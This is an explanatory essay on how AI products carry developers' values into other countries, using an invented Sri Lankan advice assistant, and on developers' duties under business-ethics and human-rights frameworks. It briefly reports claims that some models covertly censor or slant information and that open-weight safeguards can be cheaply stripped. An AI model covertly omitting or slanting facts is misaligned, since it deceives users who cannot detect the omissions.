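# Fitting AI products to local values in countries where their developers are not based

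## How AI products carry values into countries where they were not built

A chatbot, a tutoring app and a shop's customer-service assistant can all run on the same AI model, a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, says that developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Few organisations can afford that, and most of them are in the United States or China. Other countries mostly adapt existing models. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), OpenAI says most governments are in this position, though the company, which makes ChatGPT, also offers adapted versions and so has a stake in this.

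A model's developer is the organisation that trains it. The deployer turns the model into a product and offers it to users, and one company often does both. A host country is one where people use the product but the developer is not based. Its host community is everyone there whom the product affects, including people who never use it. Local values are what members of that community consider right, proper or important, whether or not they agree with one another.

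*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) argues that any widely used technology carries values, an argument that doesn't depend on machines caring about anything. Such a technology makes some outcomes more likely and puts others out of reach, so its design favours some ways of living whether or not the designer intended it. The paper cites political theorist Langdon Winner's example of low bridges in New York that hindered public transport from poorer, mostly non-white districts to wealthier public spaces. AI systems can carry a richer set of values than a bridge can, because they respond differently to different situations. For example, it makes sense to ask whether an assistant's advice is compassionate, but it makes little sense to ask this about a hammer.

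### Whose models go where

American AI products reached other continents early. When ChatGPT 3.5 was current, Lelapa AI, a South African laboratory, tested it in Zulu. The model's translations scored zero on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, according to an essay from about 2023 by the British policy institute Chatham House. Models have improved a lot since then. OpenAI now runs a pilot of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows local curricula, and it has worked on a version for the United Arab Emirates in the local Arabic dialect, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market*.

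Chinese companies work in many of the same regions. *Chinese AI firms expand South-South local language model cooperation* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, lists an animated presenter at Safaricom, Kenya's largest telephone operator, an Arabic model that Huawei launched in Cairo, a venture of the Beijing company 01.AI in Kazakhstan, and an iFlytek model for ten languages, including Malay, Thai and Vietnamese. The article is promotional and offers no evidence on how well any of these products suits local values. It does show how widely they have spread, and that low prices are one reason. African programmers can use a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek for about 27 cents per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of input.

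The United States is also a host country. In November 2026, two US House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine what it produces. If a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, alter it and run it on their own machines. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the chairmen's finding that American firms choose the Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough for the work.

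IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes three companies that use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one of them helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent programmer identified the underlying model.

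The chairmen care mostly about security and dependence, but they also write that a company that adopts a model takes in the influence of the people who trained it, "including their priorities, assumptions, and choices". They were writing about Chinese models in American firms, and the point applies equally to an American model used in Nairobi.

### An invented case

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. A company based abroad offers households in Sri Lanka an advice assistant that works in Sinhala, Tamil and English. The company pays for access to a model trained by a developer in another country, and a Sri Lankan partner checks the translations and promotes the app.

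One user asks whether to leave a job to care for a parent. Another asks whether to tell a gravely ill relative the diagnosis. Information alone can't settle either question, and two Sri Lankan families might well answer differently. The answers also affect people who are not in the conversation. The sick relative may never know the question was asked, the parent may gain or lose a carer, and siblings may have to find money.

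### One answer, from training text to screen

The answer to the first question begins to take shape in pretraining, when the developer has a model repeatedly predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and adjusts the weights after each error. The model picks up grammar and facts this way, and also which considerations usually appear together. If most of the collection's text about giving up work for a parent comes from English-language career columns, the model will readily bring up savings, burnout and gaps in a CV, and perhaps less readily a child's duty to a parent. A later section covers research that has measured such leanings. The developer alone chooses the text. The people who wrote it rarely have any say, and those who have written little online in Sinhala or Tamil hardly figure in it.

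A pretrained model continues text but does not yet reliably answer questions. The developer therefore fine-tunes it (trains it further) on a smaller, chosen set of questions paired with good answers. Preference training usually follows. People mark the better of two answers to the same question, and training makes answers like that one more probable. In one common method, the developer first trains a second model to predict these choices, then trains the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly.

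*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found that, of these steps, training on example answers did most to set the values of the models it tested, which were small open-weight models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. At intervals during training, the researchers put 550 contested questions on 11 topics to each model, drawing on prompts that people in 75 countries had written. They used another model, GPT-4o, to class every answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Fine-tuning one Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, with nearly all of the rise in the first tenth of the training. Fine-tuning the same model on a synthetic set called Alpaca instead made it no more neutral and raised its probability of giving a supportive answer by 15 points.

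Nobody built either data set to teach a view on immigration. Bhatia and colleagues suspect that the neutrality came from GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model that produced the answers in WildChat and tended to avoid taking sides. If so, OpenAI's choices about tone passed unintentionally into other companies' models through the data set.

Preference training with a standard data set changed the models' values less. On the three topics for which Bhatia and colleagues give figures, most shifts were under 15 points, though one method moved support for climate action by 27 points, a larger change than the "minimal" one they describe. They attribute the weak effect to the data, which taught the models little about values because the preferred and rejected answers expressed much the same ones. When they built pairs of answers that expressed different values, preference training did shift the models' values.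 These findings cover only small models and public controversies, and may not hold for advice about a sick parent. A Sri Lankan partner who wanted to influence the model would still do well to ask who wrote the example answers, as well as who rated them.

Some developers also write a behaviour specification, which describes how their models should act, and use it to guide training and to test the models. The best-known is OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), cited here in its October 2025 version. OpenAI revised it in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). On most moral questions, OpenAI wants its models to set out the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. But it wants them to say plainly that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery, are wrong.

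In OpenAI's example of a big personal decision, a user asks whether to break up with a partner, and the approved reply begins, "Only you can decide what's right for you." The same reply to the Sri Lankan user who may give up a job would sound modest and respectful, but it would also take a side. If the user's family makes such decisions together, the question is partly about who gets to decide, and the reply gives that decision to the user alone. A different default, such as sending every user to their elders, would take a side too.

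More capable models will not make this problem go away. OpenAI argues in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that intelligence can replace detailed rules in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, but cannot determine which trade-offs to make between values. Somebody still has to choose those trade-offs. At OpenAI, any employee may propose changes to the Spec, dozens have contributed text, and a group drawn from several departments approves the result. The company also takes public feedback. It ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people for an earlier version, but conceded that these did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

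Next, the deployer writes system instructions, which the model receives before the user's message and which the user normally does not see. OpenAI ranks the instructions its models receive. Its own fixed rules come first, then rules that only OpenAI can vary, then the deployer's instructions, then the user's, and last a set of guidelines that yield to context. (OpenAI confusingly calls the deployer a "developer".) In one of OpenAI's examples, a deployer tells the model to argue as an opponent of affirmative action. The model complies, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know why.

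Even instructions that look practical can settle a moral question. Suppose the company behind the Sri Lankan assistant, as an ordinary legal precaution, tells it: "Do not discuss diagnoses; refer the user to a doctor." The second user, who wanted to know whether to tell a relative the truth, would be sent to a doctor. That referral implies that doctors should decide who in a family may speak about a diagnosis.

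The last layer is the software around the model. Separate filter programs block some questions or answers. A memory feature stores what users have said. The interface determines which language appears first and whether a button under the answer offers care homes or a helpline. If a household shares one phone, a sick relative could learn of their diagnosis from a stored conversation before anyone in the family has decided to tell them.

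### Who can change what

Control over these points depends heavily on whether the deployer rents access to a model or downloads its weights.

| Where values enter | Rented model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Developer | Developer; others can train on more text but cannot take any out |
| Example answers and ratings | Developer, unless it sells fine-tuning to deployers | Developer first, then anyone who fine-tunes the download |
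| Behaviour specification | Developer | Developer, through its training; others can train the behaviour away |
| System instructions | Deployer, within the developer's limits | Deployer |
| Filters and interface | Developer and deployer | Deployer |

A Sri Lankan university could retrain an open-weight model on answers written by local people, without asking permission. But someone else could strip out the model's safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner put the cost of doing this to one recent Chinese model at a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The original developer cannot recall the copies, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, so it cannot correct a mistake in them either.

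A local partner controls only what its contract with the deployer allows. Users control their messages and any settings the app offers, and they can add context, such as that their siblings expect to be consulted. The parent and the sick relative have no control over the product.

### Language, facts, law and values

Companies use the word "localization" to mean adapting a product made for many countries to the conditions of one. This involves at least four tasks: adapting the product to local languages and accents, local laws, cultural norms and values, and local facts. OpenAI names the first three separately. A product can do well at one task and fail at another.

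The question about the diagnosis needs all four. The assistant needs a Tamil or Sinhala word for the illness that a family would use, and it needs to know which nearby hospitals care for the dying and what the law provides about a patient's medical information. Knowing these things does not settle the question of values, which is whether a daughter who keeps the news from her mother is being kind or wronging her. The people involved may disagree about that.

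OpenAI's rules include an example of a reply with correct facts but misplaced judgment. If a user asks what a jirga is and whether Afghans still use them, the model should describe a council of elders that settles disputes under customary law, and mention both its local standing and the criticism of some rulings on human-rights grounds. The reply that OpenAI marks as a violation correctly calls the jirga a tribal council that people still use, but adds that modern courts should probably replace it.

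DeepSeek's models are a commercial example. In an April 2026 letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee repeated a finding from the Select Committee's earlier report on DeepSeek that Chinese state-backed models "covertly censor and manipulate information" in line with Chinese rules. An American who asks such a model about Chinese politics may therefore get an answer in fluent English with omissions that no American law requires and few Americans would approve of. The finding comes from lawmakers who want these models kept out of sensitive work, and a booking assistant will seldom be asked such questions. But users could not detect the omissions from the quality of the English, and neither could testers who checked only the language.

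Law and values can also differ, and a product meant to fit both can easily end up serving government policy too. The Emirati version of ChatGPT was planned to be fluent in the local dialect and to restrict content in line with Emirati law and social values. According to eWeek, one person involved also told the news site Semafor that a key goal was to "project a political line consistent with the monarchy's". If this single anonymous account is accurate, the product would follow the wishes of the state, which residents may or may not share.

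OpenAI has since set limits on such changes. It promises that localization will not change the substance or balance of facts in ChatGPT, though it may change language or tone, and that users will see a notice wherever the law has forced an omission. The promise covers only OpenAI's own consumer products. OpenAI encourages other companies that build on its models to follow the same principles but does not require them to, so a deployer like the one in the Sri Lankan case could adapt its assistant to a ministry's wishes without telling the households that use it.

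## What developers owe to people in countries where they are not based

A company that quietly adapts its assistant to a ministry's wishes may be breaking no law or contract. Anyone who thinks the company has wronged the households that rely on the assistant has to show that it had some other duty to them. Philosophers, lawyers and UN officials have given several grounds for such a duty, but these grounds support different duties, and each faces a serious objection.

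### Harm that a developer can foresee

The simplest argument starts from a rule that few people dispute: a company should not do serious harm that it can foresee and could avoid at reasonable cost. This rule applies abroad as well as at home. A developer that sells access to its model in Sri Lanka knows that people there will ask about illness, debt and marriage. If it has tested the model mostly in English, it knows that some of the answers in Sinhala and Tamil will be bad enough to hurt someone. It could find many of those answers by testing, so it has a duty to test and to fix what it finds.

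Whether an AI product causes harm also depends on the choices of deployers and users, as BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* points out. No developer can predict every combination of those choices, so a developer can fairly defend itself against blame for one particular answer. It is still responsible for looking for the dangers that it could have found.

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) set out how every company, whatever its size, should look for such dangers and divide the responsibility for them. A company should have a public human-rights policy approved by its most senior managers. It should assess its likely effects on people's rights before it enters a market or launches a product, and regularly afterwards. As part of this, it should directly consult the people it may affect, allowing for language barriers.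 It should then give particular staff the responsibility and budget for acting on the findings, check whether the measures work, and tell outsiders enough to judge them. If it can't deal with everything at once, it should start with the most severe harms, judged by their gravity, the number of people affected and whether the damage can be undone.

In the Sri Lankan case, the company would have to speak to patients and carers in both languages before launch and ask them, among other things, who else uses their phones. A translation check by the local partner wouldn't be enough, because the partner wants the launch to go ahead and is checking only the wording.

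Few AI companies seem to work this way. In *Building LLMs?*, Popken and Raman (2026) report from interviews with companies that most assessment of human-rights risk, if it happens at all, happens when someone builds a model into a product. No company told them that it had evaluated harms in many countries at once. They propose testing the model itself, with tasks that each correspond to a specific risk to a specific right. Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025) set out this proposal in full in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*.

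The Guiding Principles have moral and political weight but little legal force. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them unanimously in June 2011, but they do not create new obligations in international law, according to their text, which the organisation Shift publishes with commentary. Legal liability depends mostly on national law, and international law doesn't generally require a company's home state to regulate what the company does abroad. Global Issues' *UN rights chief* (2025) reports that the UN human rights chief said courts in Brazil, the United Kingdom, the United States, Thailand and Colombia had recently found that companies can be answerable for abuses linked to their operations or supply chains. Governments were still negotiating a binding treaty at that time.

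Guidance written for AI is mostly voluntary too. The OECD, a club of mainly rich countries, published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* in February 2026, with six steps that closely follow the UN's. The law firm Freshfields notes that companies should consider a system's geographic and social setting and its foreseeable misuse. The European Union's AI Act is binding, and requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights. But it lets companies export systems that it bans within the EU. *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), from the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, criticises this as a double standard.

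### Causing harm, contributing to it and being linked to it

How much a company must do depends on its part in the harm. Ruggie (2016), who wrote the Guiding Principles, distinguished three kinds of involvement, each with its own responsibility.

| Involvement | What the company should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | Stop, prevent a repetition and help put the damage right | The deployer's memory feature reveals a diagnosis to everyone who shares a phone |
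| It contributes to the harm | Stop its own part, press the others to stop theirs and help put the damage right | The developer's model gives dangerous advice in Tamil, and the deployer never tested it in Tamil |
| A business partner does the harm, and the company's product is involved | Press the partner to stop, look for more influence if it has too little, and consider leaving | The deployer breaks the developer's rules and passes conversations to the police |

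In the last case the developer doesn't have to compensate anyone, though it may choose to help. But a developer that rents out its model usually has a lot of influence over the deployer, because it can end the deployer's access.

The deployer has much less influence over the developer. If a small company complains about bad answers in Tamil, a large developer can ignore it. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights recommends that businesses join forces, since many buy from the same few developers, and write their demands into purchase contracts. It also insists that a company remains responsible for AI that somebody else built. It cites Spain's national football league, which contested a fine over biometric checks in stadiums by arguing that it was not the one processing the data.

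The Guiding Principles predate open-weight models, so what follows is an inference about how they apply to publishers of open weights. Before release, a publisher is in the same position as any other developer, and if it knowingly releases a model that gives dangerous medical advice in Tamil, it contributes to the harm. After release, it has almost no influence, because it can't recall the copies and often doesn't know who is running them. Nearly all of its responsibility therefore falls before release, when it can still test the model, document its weaknesses or withhold it. If a Sri Lankan university then retrains the model and offers it to patients, the university takes on a deployer's responsibilities, as well as a developer's responsibilities for whatever its own training changed.

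All of this concerns human rights, which cover only part of what people value. "Only you can decide" may be the wrong thing to tell someone whose family makes decisions together, but it violates nobody's rights. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan et al., 2025) points out that international law includes a right to take part in cultural life, and that communities may preserve their heritage and pass it on. A tutoring product could plausibly damage that right if it left a country's traditions out of its schools for a generation, but a single ill-fitting answer could not. A duty to fit local values, as opposed to a duty to avoid harm, therefore needs a basis other than human rights.

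### Profit, and the users' own choice

Developers' obligations to people in host countries might come partly from the money they earn there, through subscriptions and fees from deployers. A company that earns money from people owes them fair terms, especially when it alone writes the terms. Poorer countries also supply much of what goes into AI products. *At the Tensions of South and North* (Png, 2022) lists commercial data, labour for labelling it, minerals for the hardware, and places to try out unfinished systems. People who help make a product and then pay for it should at least be told if they are getting a worse version than customers elsewhere.

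This argument applies strongly to a developer that charges Sri Lankan households the American price for a model that works less well in Tamil, and hardly at all to one that gives its model weights away and earns nothing in the country. It does not require equal quality everywhere, since a weaker product at a lower price can be fair if the buyer knows about the weakness.

The natural reply is that nobody has to use a chatbot. If a woman in Kandy has tried a foreign assistant and likes it, including its foreign outlook, outsiders are being condescending when they tell her the company has wronged her.

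Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, doubt that such choices are as free as they look. They borrow the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of domination, in which one party dominates another if it can arbitrarily restrict the other's options, even if the other never notices. They argue that developers do this by fixing in advance how people can interact with a model. They also expect Western systems to become hard to avoid in public life, because most countries can't afford to build their own. This prediction has held up only partly. A Sri Lankan deployer can now choose between American and Chinese models and can download and retrain some of them, though nearly all the good ones are still foreign.

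A user's free choice excuses a good deal, but only what the user knew about and could refuse, and only towards that user. Nobody in Kandy can consent to system instructions that the app doesn't show, or to changes that a ministry requested privately. A user's choice also doesn't excuse the developer towards the sick relative in the Sri Lankan case, who made no choice at all.

### Power without a vote

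Even if a product is cheap, popular and mostly harmless, its developer decides how millions of people in other countries will get advice, and many people think anyone with that power should answer to those it affects. A company faces voters, courts and regulators at home, but Sri Lankans have no vote in the developer's country, and their own regulator may have no practical way to reach a company without staff or property in Sri Lanka. A report for the UN Human Rights Council described national legal remedies against companies as "patchy, unpredictable, often ineffective and fragile", and found the problems worse in cross-border cases. Host countries also write few of the rules. Png cites a count in which Europe and North America accounted for 58% of AI policy and governance frameworks and Africa for 1.4%. On this view, if nobody else can make the developer answerable, it must make itself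 answerable by publishing its rules, explaining its changes and responding to objections.

One objection to this is that a country's values are the business of its own institutions. If the problem is that a country has no regulator, the solution is to create one. A foreign company that decides what Sri Lankans value gains power over them, however good its intentions. Much of this objection is right. Companies should obey legitimate local law, and under the Guiding Principles they should not undermine a state's ability to meet its own human-rights obligations.

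But a government and its people can want different things, as the Emirati version of ChatGPT may show if the anonymous account of its political purpose is accurate. The United Nations holds that a company is responsible for respecting human rights whether or not the state meets its own obligations, and expects the company to honour those rights as far as it can where local rules conflict with them. (The next section discusses such conflicts.) Deferring to the state also gives a company no guidance on some everyday questions. No ministry has issued a rule on whether a daughter should tell her mother about a diagnosis, and few people would want one, but the assistant still has to respond when asked, so the company has to decide how it should.

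### The colonial critique

Some writers see this as a continuation of colonial rule. They use the word "coloniality" for domination that outlasts the colonies, including domination over what counts as knowledge. *Decolonial AI Alignment* (Varshney, 2023) traces the recent work on coloniality in AI to a 2020 paper by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac. Writers in this tradition accuse AI companies of extracting labour, materials and data from poorer countries, as colonial powers once did. They also describe control through surveillance, automated decisions about people's lives, and systems that police who belongs where.

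Varshney, a researcher at IBM, adds the charge that developers can impose their ethics on users as colonial powers did. Besides taking land and labour, colonial powers changed what colonised people believed to be right, for instance by displacing African communal traditions and treating Indian moral philosophy as mere religion. That was a wrong in itself, apart from the violence that went with it. A developer that treats its own ethics as universally correct, and gives others no means of changing the model, puts its users in a similar position, because they have to live with its ideas of right and wrong. Even without greed, imposing a humane and well-argued ethic on people who had no part in the argument would be wrong.

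Varshney's remedy is for developers to be open by letting others alter their models, involving society in shaping them, and admitting kinds of knowledge that Western philosophy has excluded. The paper borrows the Hindu idea of viśeṣa-dharma, right conduct that depends on context. Its practical example is UlizaLlama. Jacaranda Health, an organisation that works on maternal health in East Africa, made it by training Meta's Llama 2 further on 322 million tokens of Kiswahili, which no closed model would have allowed.

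The comparison with colonialism has limits, since AI products reached countries such as Sri Lanka without conquest. Developers have also given up some control since 2023, at least in their written policies. OpenAI's policy of setting out differing cultural views leaves some room for moral variety. Varshney's charge still fits the company's fixed rules, because people in host countries have almost no part in writing them. Openness also carries a risk that tends to be understated in the argument, because anyone who can add Kiswahili to a model can also remove its safeguards.

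A harder objection is that a foreign company has no standing to interpret somebody else's culture. An American developer told to respect Sri Lankan values may produce a caricature in which every daughter obeys her elders. The decolonial writers call this fault sociological essentialism, the use of broad categories that erase the differences within a group. Varshney's framework is open to the same criticism because it starts from Hinduism, which a Buddhist, Muslim or Christian family in Sri Lanka might not want any more than they want Californian values.

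The objection is right about who should do the interpreting, but it doesn't show that a company can stay out of the matter, because every default answer favours somebody's way of deciding. So the company should ask people in the country, pay them for the work, and accept their corrections. Even then, their involvement can be empty. Png describes a "paradox of participation", in which organisations include more people without giving up control of money, agendas or decisions. A later section covers evidence on when participation changes the product.

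### Where lawyers and teachers are scarce

Mistakes do more harm when there is nobody to catch them. Someone in London who gets bad legal information from a chatbot can often check it with a lawyer or a free advice centre, but someone who used the chatbot because there was no lawyer can't. A developer that knows people rely on its product in this way, and accepts them as customers, should therefore be more careful where professionals are scarce than where there are plenty.

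Popken and Raman, who work with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed 56 experts and practitioners in law, education and journalism, in 24 countries across seven regions. With some exceptions, people in the Global South (roughly, the poorer and formerly colonised countries) used language models for more ambitious tasks, and those in richer regions were more cautious. Where institutions were overstretched, the models had begun to stand in for lawyers, teachers and journalists. People in Africa, Asia, South America and the Middle East mostly described the effects on their communities as good.

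The same product can both help people and put them at risk. In Singapore's small claims tribunals, which operate without lawyers, a chatbot explains to people how to file their documents. It saves them legal fees, but they may lose the case if it is wrong. An interviewee in the United Arab Emirates described an AI tutor that translates lessons between English and Arabic for thousands of students. In Mexico, one teacher had students check ChatGPT's answers to mathematics and physics questions, but some schools there have only one computer, and some teachers had received no guidance.

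These interviews show that such uses exist and that practitioners often welcome them, but they don't measure how common the uses are or how often anyone comes to harm. The study didn't cover medicine, so applying the argument to the Sri Lankan family's questions about illness goes beyond the evidence. Some of the examples also fit the theory loosely, since Singapore and the Emirates are rich and Singapore's tribunals are designed to work without lawyers.

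The same evidence supports the most practical objection to all these duties, that they cost money. If the assistant brings in $200,000 a year from Sri Lanka, and proper testing and consultation would cost $300,000, the company leaves and households lose even an imperfect adviser. Speakers of the smallest languages and the poorest customers would lose their services first, and the people whom Popken and Raman interviewed would probably not welcome that.

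One can accept most of this objection and still hold that companies have these duties. Under the Guiding Principles, a company can scale its methods to its size and the severity of the harm, and it should consider how leaving a harmful partnership would affect people's rights before it leaves. Kriebitz and colleagues describe a similar idea in international law, where each party's obligations depend on what it is able to do. Companies can also share much of the cost. For example, ten deployers that use the same model in Tamil can jointly pay for one set of tests. But the objection doesn't justify every product that is better than nothing on average. If an assistant helps most users but tells some of them to stop taking their medicine, the company has to fix that or withdraw the medical function, whatever the market is worth.

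### Fair claims and fiduciary duties

Two recent philosophical accounts try to state more exactly who owes what to whom. *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) treats alignment, the task of getting AI to act on the right goals or values, as dealing fairly with competing claims. On this account, a model can go wrong in any of the relations between the AI system, its user, its developer and society. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) picks out one such failure, in which a system advances the developer's interests at the user's expense. Gabriel and Keeling's account builds on *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), which argued that people with different moral beliefs need principles they can all accept as fair, and that developers should look for these instead of trying to discover the true morality.

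One advantage of this account is that it gives the sick mother, as a member of society, a claim on how the model behaves, even though she never uses it. An assistant that did everything her daughter asked could treat her unfairly. The account is less clear about which society it means. A product used in a hundred countries affects a hundred societies, and a principle that seems fair in one may not seem fair in another. Somebody also has to run the fair process, and if the developer does, the worry about unaccountable power arises again.

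Lange focuses on the relationship between user and developer, and argues that developers of assistants for extended use are fiduciaries. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who has discretion over another person's important interests and has undertaken to act for that person. Developers control things that matter to users' welfare, such as their mental health and their ability to make decisions. Users can't inspect the training or the monitoring, and they come to rely on the system as they confide in it over weeks and months. The most important step in the argument is showing that developers have undertaken to act for users. An assistant built to seem attentive and concerned invites people to trust that it is on their side, and in Lange's view this binds the developer even if the small print disclaims any such duty.

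Four duties follow: loyalty, care, good faith and candour. They would limit how far a developer may train a model to keep people using it, and would require the developer to watch for harm across its users and announce important changes. A developer can breach these duties without hurting anyone, just as a trustee who secretly profits from a trust does wrong even if the trust grows. Two companies that share control also share the duties. The theory would probably cover the Sri Lankan assistant, which remembers its users and advises them on family matters. It would not cover a translation tool that someone uses once, and Lange leaves open whether it applies to open weights that people run themselves.

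Critics can say that users already have a contract, and that fiduciary duties are only the terms the parties would have agreed on anyway. Lange notes this view without trying to refute it. The theory also leaves two gaps for host communities. First, a developer would owe the duties to each user separately, so they wouldn't protect the mother, and loyalty to the daughter might even put the mother at a disadvantage. Second, the theory grew out of legal traditions about trusts and agents, which don't determine what a person's interests are. An adviser in one tradition would serve the daughter by protecting her career, while in another, caring well for her parent would be among her own interests. A loyal developer would still have to find out which view its user holds.

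### Minimum duties and praiseworthy extras

A duty belongs to the minimum if breaking it wrongs somebody, who may then complain. An extra deserves praise, but nobody can demand it.

At a minimum, every company involved should search for serious harm and deal with what it finds. How thorough the search must be depends on the company. A small deployer might interview a few dozen people and try several hundred questions in each language. A large developer should test in every language in which it sells the product, and a publisher of open weights has to finish its search before release.

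A company should also tell users whose model they are talking to, in which languages it performs badly, and whether a government asked for changes to its answers. Disclosing this takes little effort, so companies would have almost no reason to leave small markets over it. Anyone who defends a product by saying that users choose it freely has to accept disclosure, because users need this information to make that choice.

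Companies must also not steer users towards choices that profit the company at the users' expense, or sacrifice other people's interests to please a user. They owe a reasoned answer to people in the host country who object. A later section covers complaint procedures and the law behind them.

Fitting a product to local values is mostly optional for developers. A company has no duty to enter a country, and one that enters Sri Lanka need not make its assistant sound Sri Lankan. But it should avoid presenting its own country's answer to a disputed family question as the only reasonable one, since this takes little effort and can be done in every country at once. Developers are not ordinarily obliged to pay for collections of Tamil text, publish model weights so that others can adapt them, or give local people a share of the revenue or a binding vote.

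Critics of coloniality would include that vote in the minimum that developers owe. They have a good case wherever people can no longer avoid the product, for example because a court or a school system depends on it. Developers can't then argue that people are free not to use the product, and the people affected by the model's behaviour can fairly demand a say in it.

A developer can't make up for failing to meet the minimum by doing extra good elsewhere. The United Nations states explicitly that a company's good works do not offset a failure to respect rights, so a developer that pays for a Tamil archive still has to fix its product's dangerous medical advice.

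## Which local values to follow and which to refuse

A company that wants its assistant to suit Sri Lankan households can't simply adopt Sri Lankan values, because Sri Lankans disagree with one another and some local practices hurt people. It also can't simply apply its own country's values. In *Culture and Development Ethics*, Gasper (1996) asked how people who work on development in poorer countries could stop assuming that European cultures are valid for everyone without treating every culture as beyond criticism. Business ethicists had studied the same problem for factories in the 1980s, and much of their work applies to AI products.

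### Why disagreement doesn't settle the matter

People who argue for deferring to local values usually start from the fact that societies disagree about right and wrong. They then claim that no standard stands above all societies, so an act is right in a society if that society believes it is. They conclude that a foreign company should follow local beliefs and keep its objections to itself.

Disagreement between countries about what is right doesn't by itself show that what is right varies by country. People have also disagreed about what causes cholera, yet its cause is the same everywhere. Morality may be unlike medicine in this respect, but showing that would take a further argument.

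Even if the second step were true, it wouldn't follow that outsiders should defer. If a society's beliefs make an act right, then a company from a society that believes in spreading its values is right to spread them. "Outsiders should defer" is also a moral rule meant to bind every society, which contradicts the argument's premise that no such rules exist. The British philosopher Bernard Williams made this objection in 1972.

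Relativism also has consequences that few people accept. The American business ethicists Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee describe one: "No matter how bizarre, their ethics would be on a par with everyone else's." A Sri Lankan woman who campaigns against a custom would be wrong by definition until most of her compatriots agreed with her.

A company has better reasons to be cautious. Outsiders misread customs, local people live with the results, and communities have a right to govern themselves. But these reasons have limits. A community's right to govern itself does not justify a practice that keeps half of its members from speaking.

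### Donaldson's test

Donaldson (1985), in *Multinational decision-making*, considered managers who find a host country's standards for pollution, discrimination or pay too low compared with those at home. The paper offers them an "ethical algorithm", in which they first ask why the host country accepts the practice.

If the host country accepts a practice because of its level of economic development, the company may go along with it only if people in the company's home country would accept it at a similar level of development. A poor country, for example, might reasonably put up with more smoke from a factory that helps people get enough to eat. If the reason is cultural tradition, the company may go along only if it cannot do business successfully in the country without the practice, and the practice does not clearly violate a basic right.

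Donaldson's 1989 book, *The Ethics of International Business*, listed ten such rights, including physical security, subsistence, minimal education and freedom from discrimination. Enderle (2015), in *'Business and Human Rights' from Donaldson to Ruggie*, notes that Donaldson offered the list as a first consensus and did not allow companies to trade off one right against another. Enderle was unconvinced by the philosophical case for the ten rights and thought the UN Guiding Principles were probably more useful to managers than Donaldson's algorithm.

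The economic half of the test works well for AI. Suppose the company wants to offer a symptom checker in Tamil because doctors are scarce where people will use it, but the checker makes more mistakes than the company's home regulator would allow. People at home might accept a higher error rate if they too had few doctors, but they would be unlikely to accept a checker whose error rate nobody had measured.

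The cultural half of the test works badly for chatbots. It suits practices such as petty bribery, which a factory owner may be unable to avoid without leaving the country. A chatbot company can nearly always refuse to follow a custom and still do business. Applied strictly, the test would forbid any adaptation that people at home thought wrong, including harmless ones.

### Moral free space

Donaldson and Dunfee left more room for local norms in a theory they published in 1994 and expanded in 1999. They imagine a contract that all rational people would accept as the basis for economic life. The contract lets communities, such as countries, professions or firms, make their own rules within a "moral free space". The limits of that space are hypernorms, principles so basic that people judge all other norms by them.

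To use the theory, a company first asks whether a local norm is authentic. Most members of the community must follow it, and they must be free to speak against it and to leave. Without those freedoms, people may obey only out of fear. The company then checks the norm against hypernorms, and a norm that breaks one has no moral force.

Two authentic norms can both pass and still conflict, and for this Donaldson and Dunfee give six rules of thumb:

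- Dealings within one community that do outsiders no serious harm follow that community's norms.
- If a community has its own way of settling such conflicts, the company should use it, again provided that outsiders come to no serious harm.
- The norms of a more extensive community take priority over those of a smaller one.
- Norms that sustain the economic system take priority over norms that damage it.
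- A norm gains weight if it fits a pattern found in other communities.
- Precise norms usually take priority over vague ones.

The third rule is dangerous in a country with minorities. Applied mechanically in Sri Lanka, it would favour the Sinhala majority over Tamils in almost every dispute.

Much also depends on how a company recognises a hypernorm. Scherer (2015), in *Can Hypernorms Be Justified?*, reproduces Donaldson and Dunfee's checklist. It lists eleven kinds of supporting evidence, such as agreement with the major religions, support from international organisations and the laws of many countries. It also lists three kinds of counter-evidence, including that applying the supposed hypernorm would violate a widely recognised human right.

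### Sex discrimination, and who decides

Don Mayer and Anita Cava objected in 1995 that the theory might not condemn sex discrimination. International bodies and many national laws oppose such discrimination, but religious authorities in several traditions and some countries' laws assign different roles to men and women. The checklist counts both as evidence but includes no method for weighing them.

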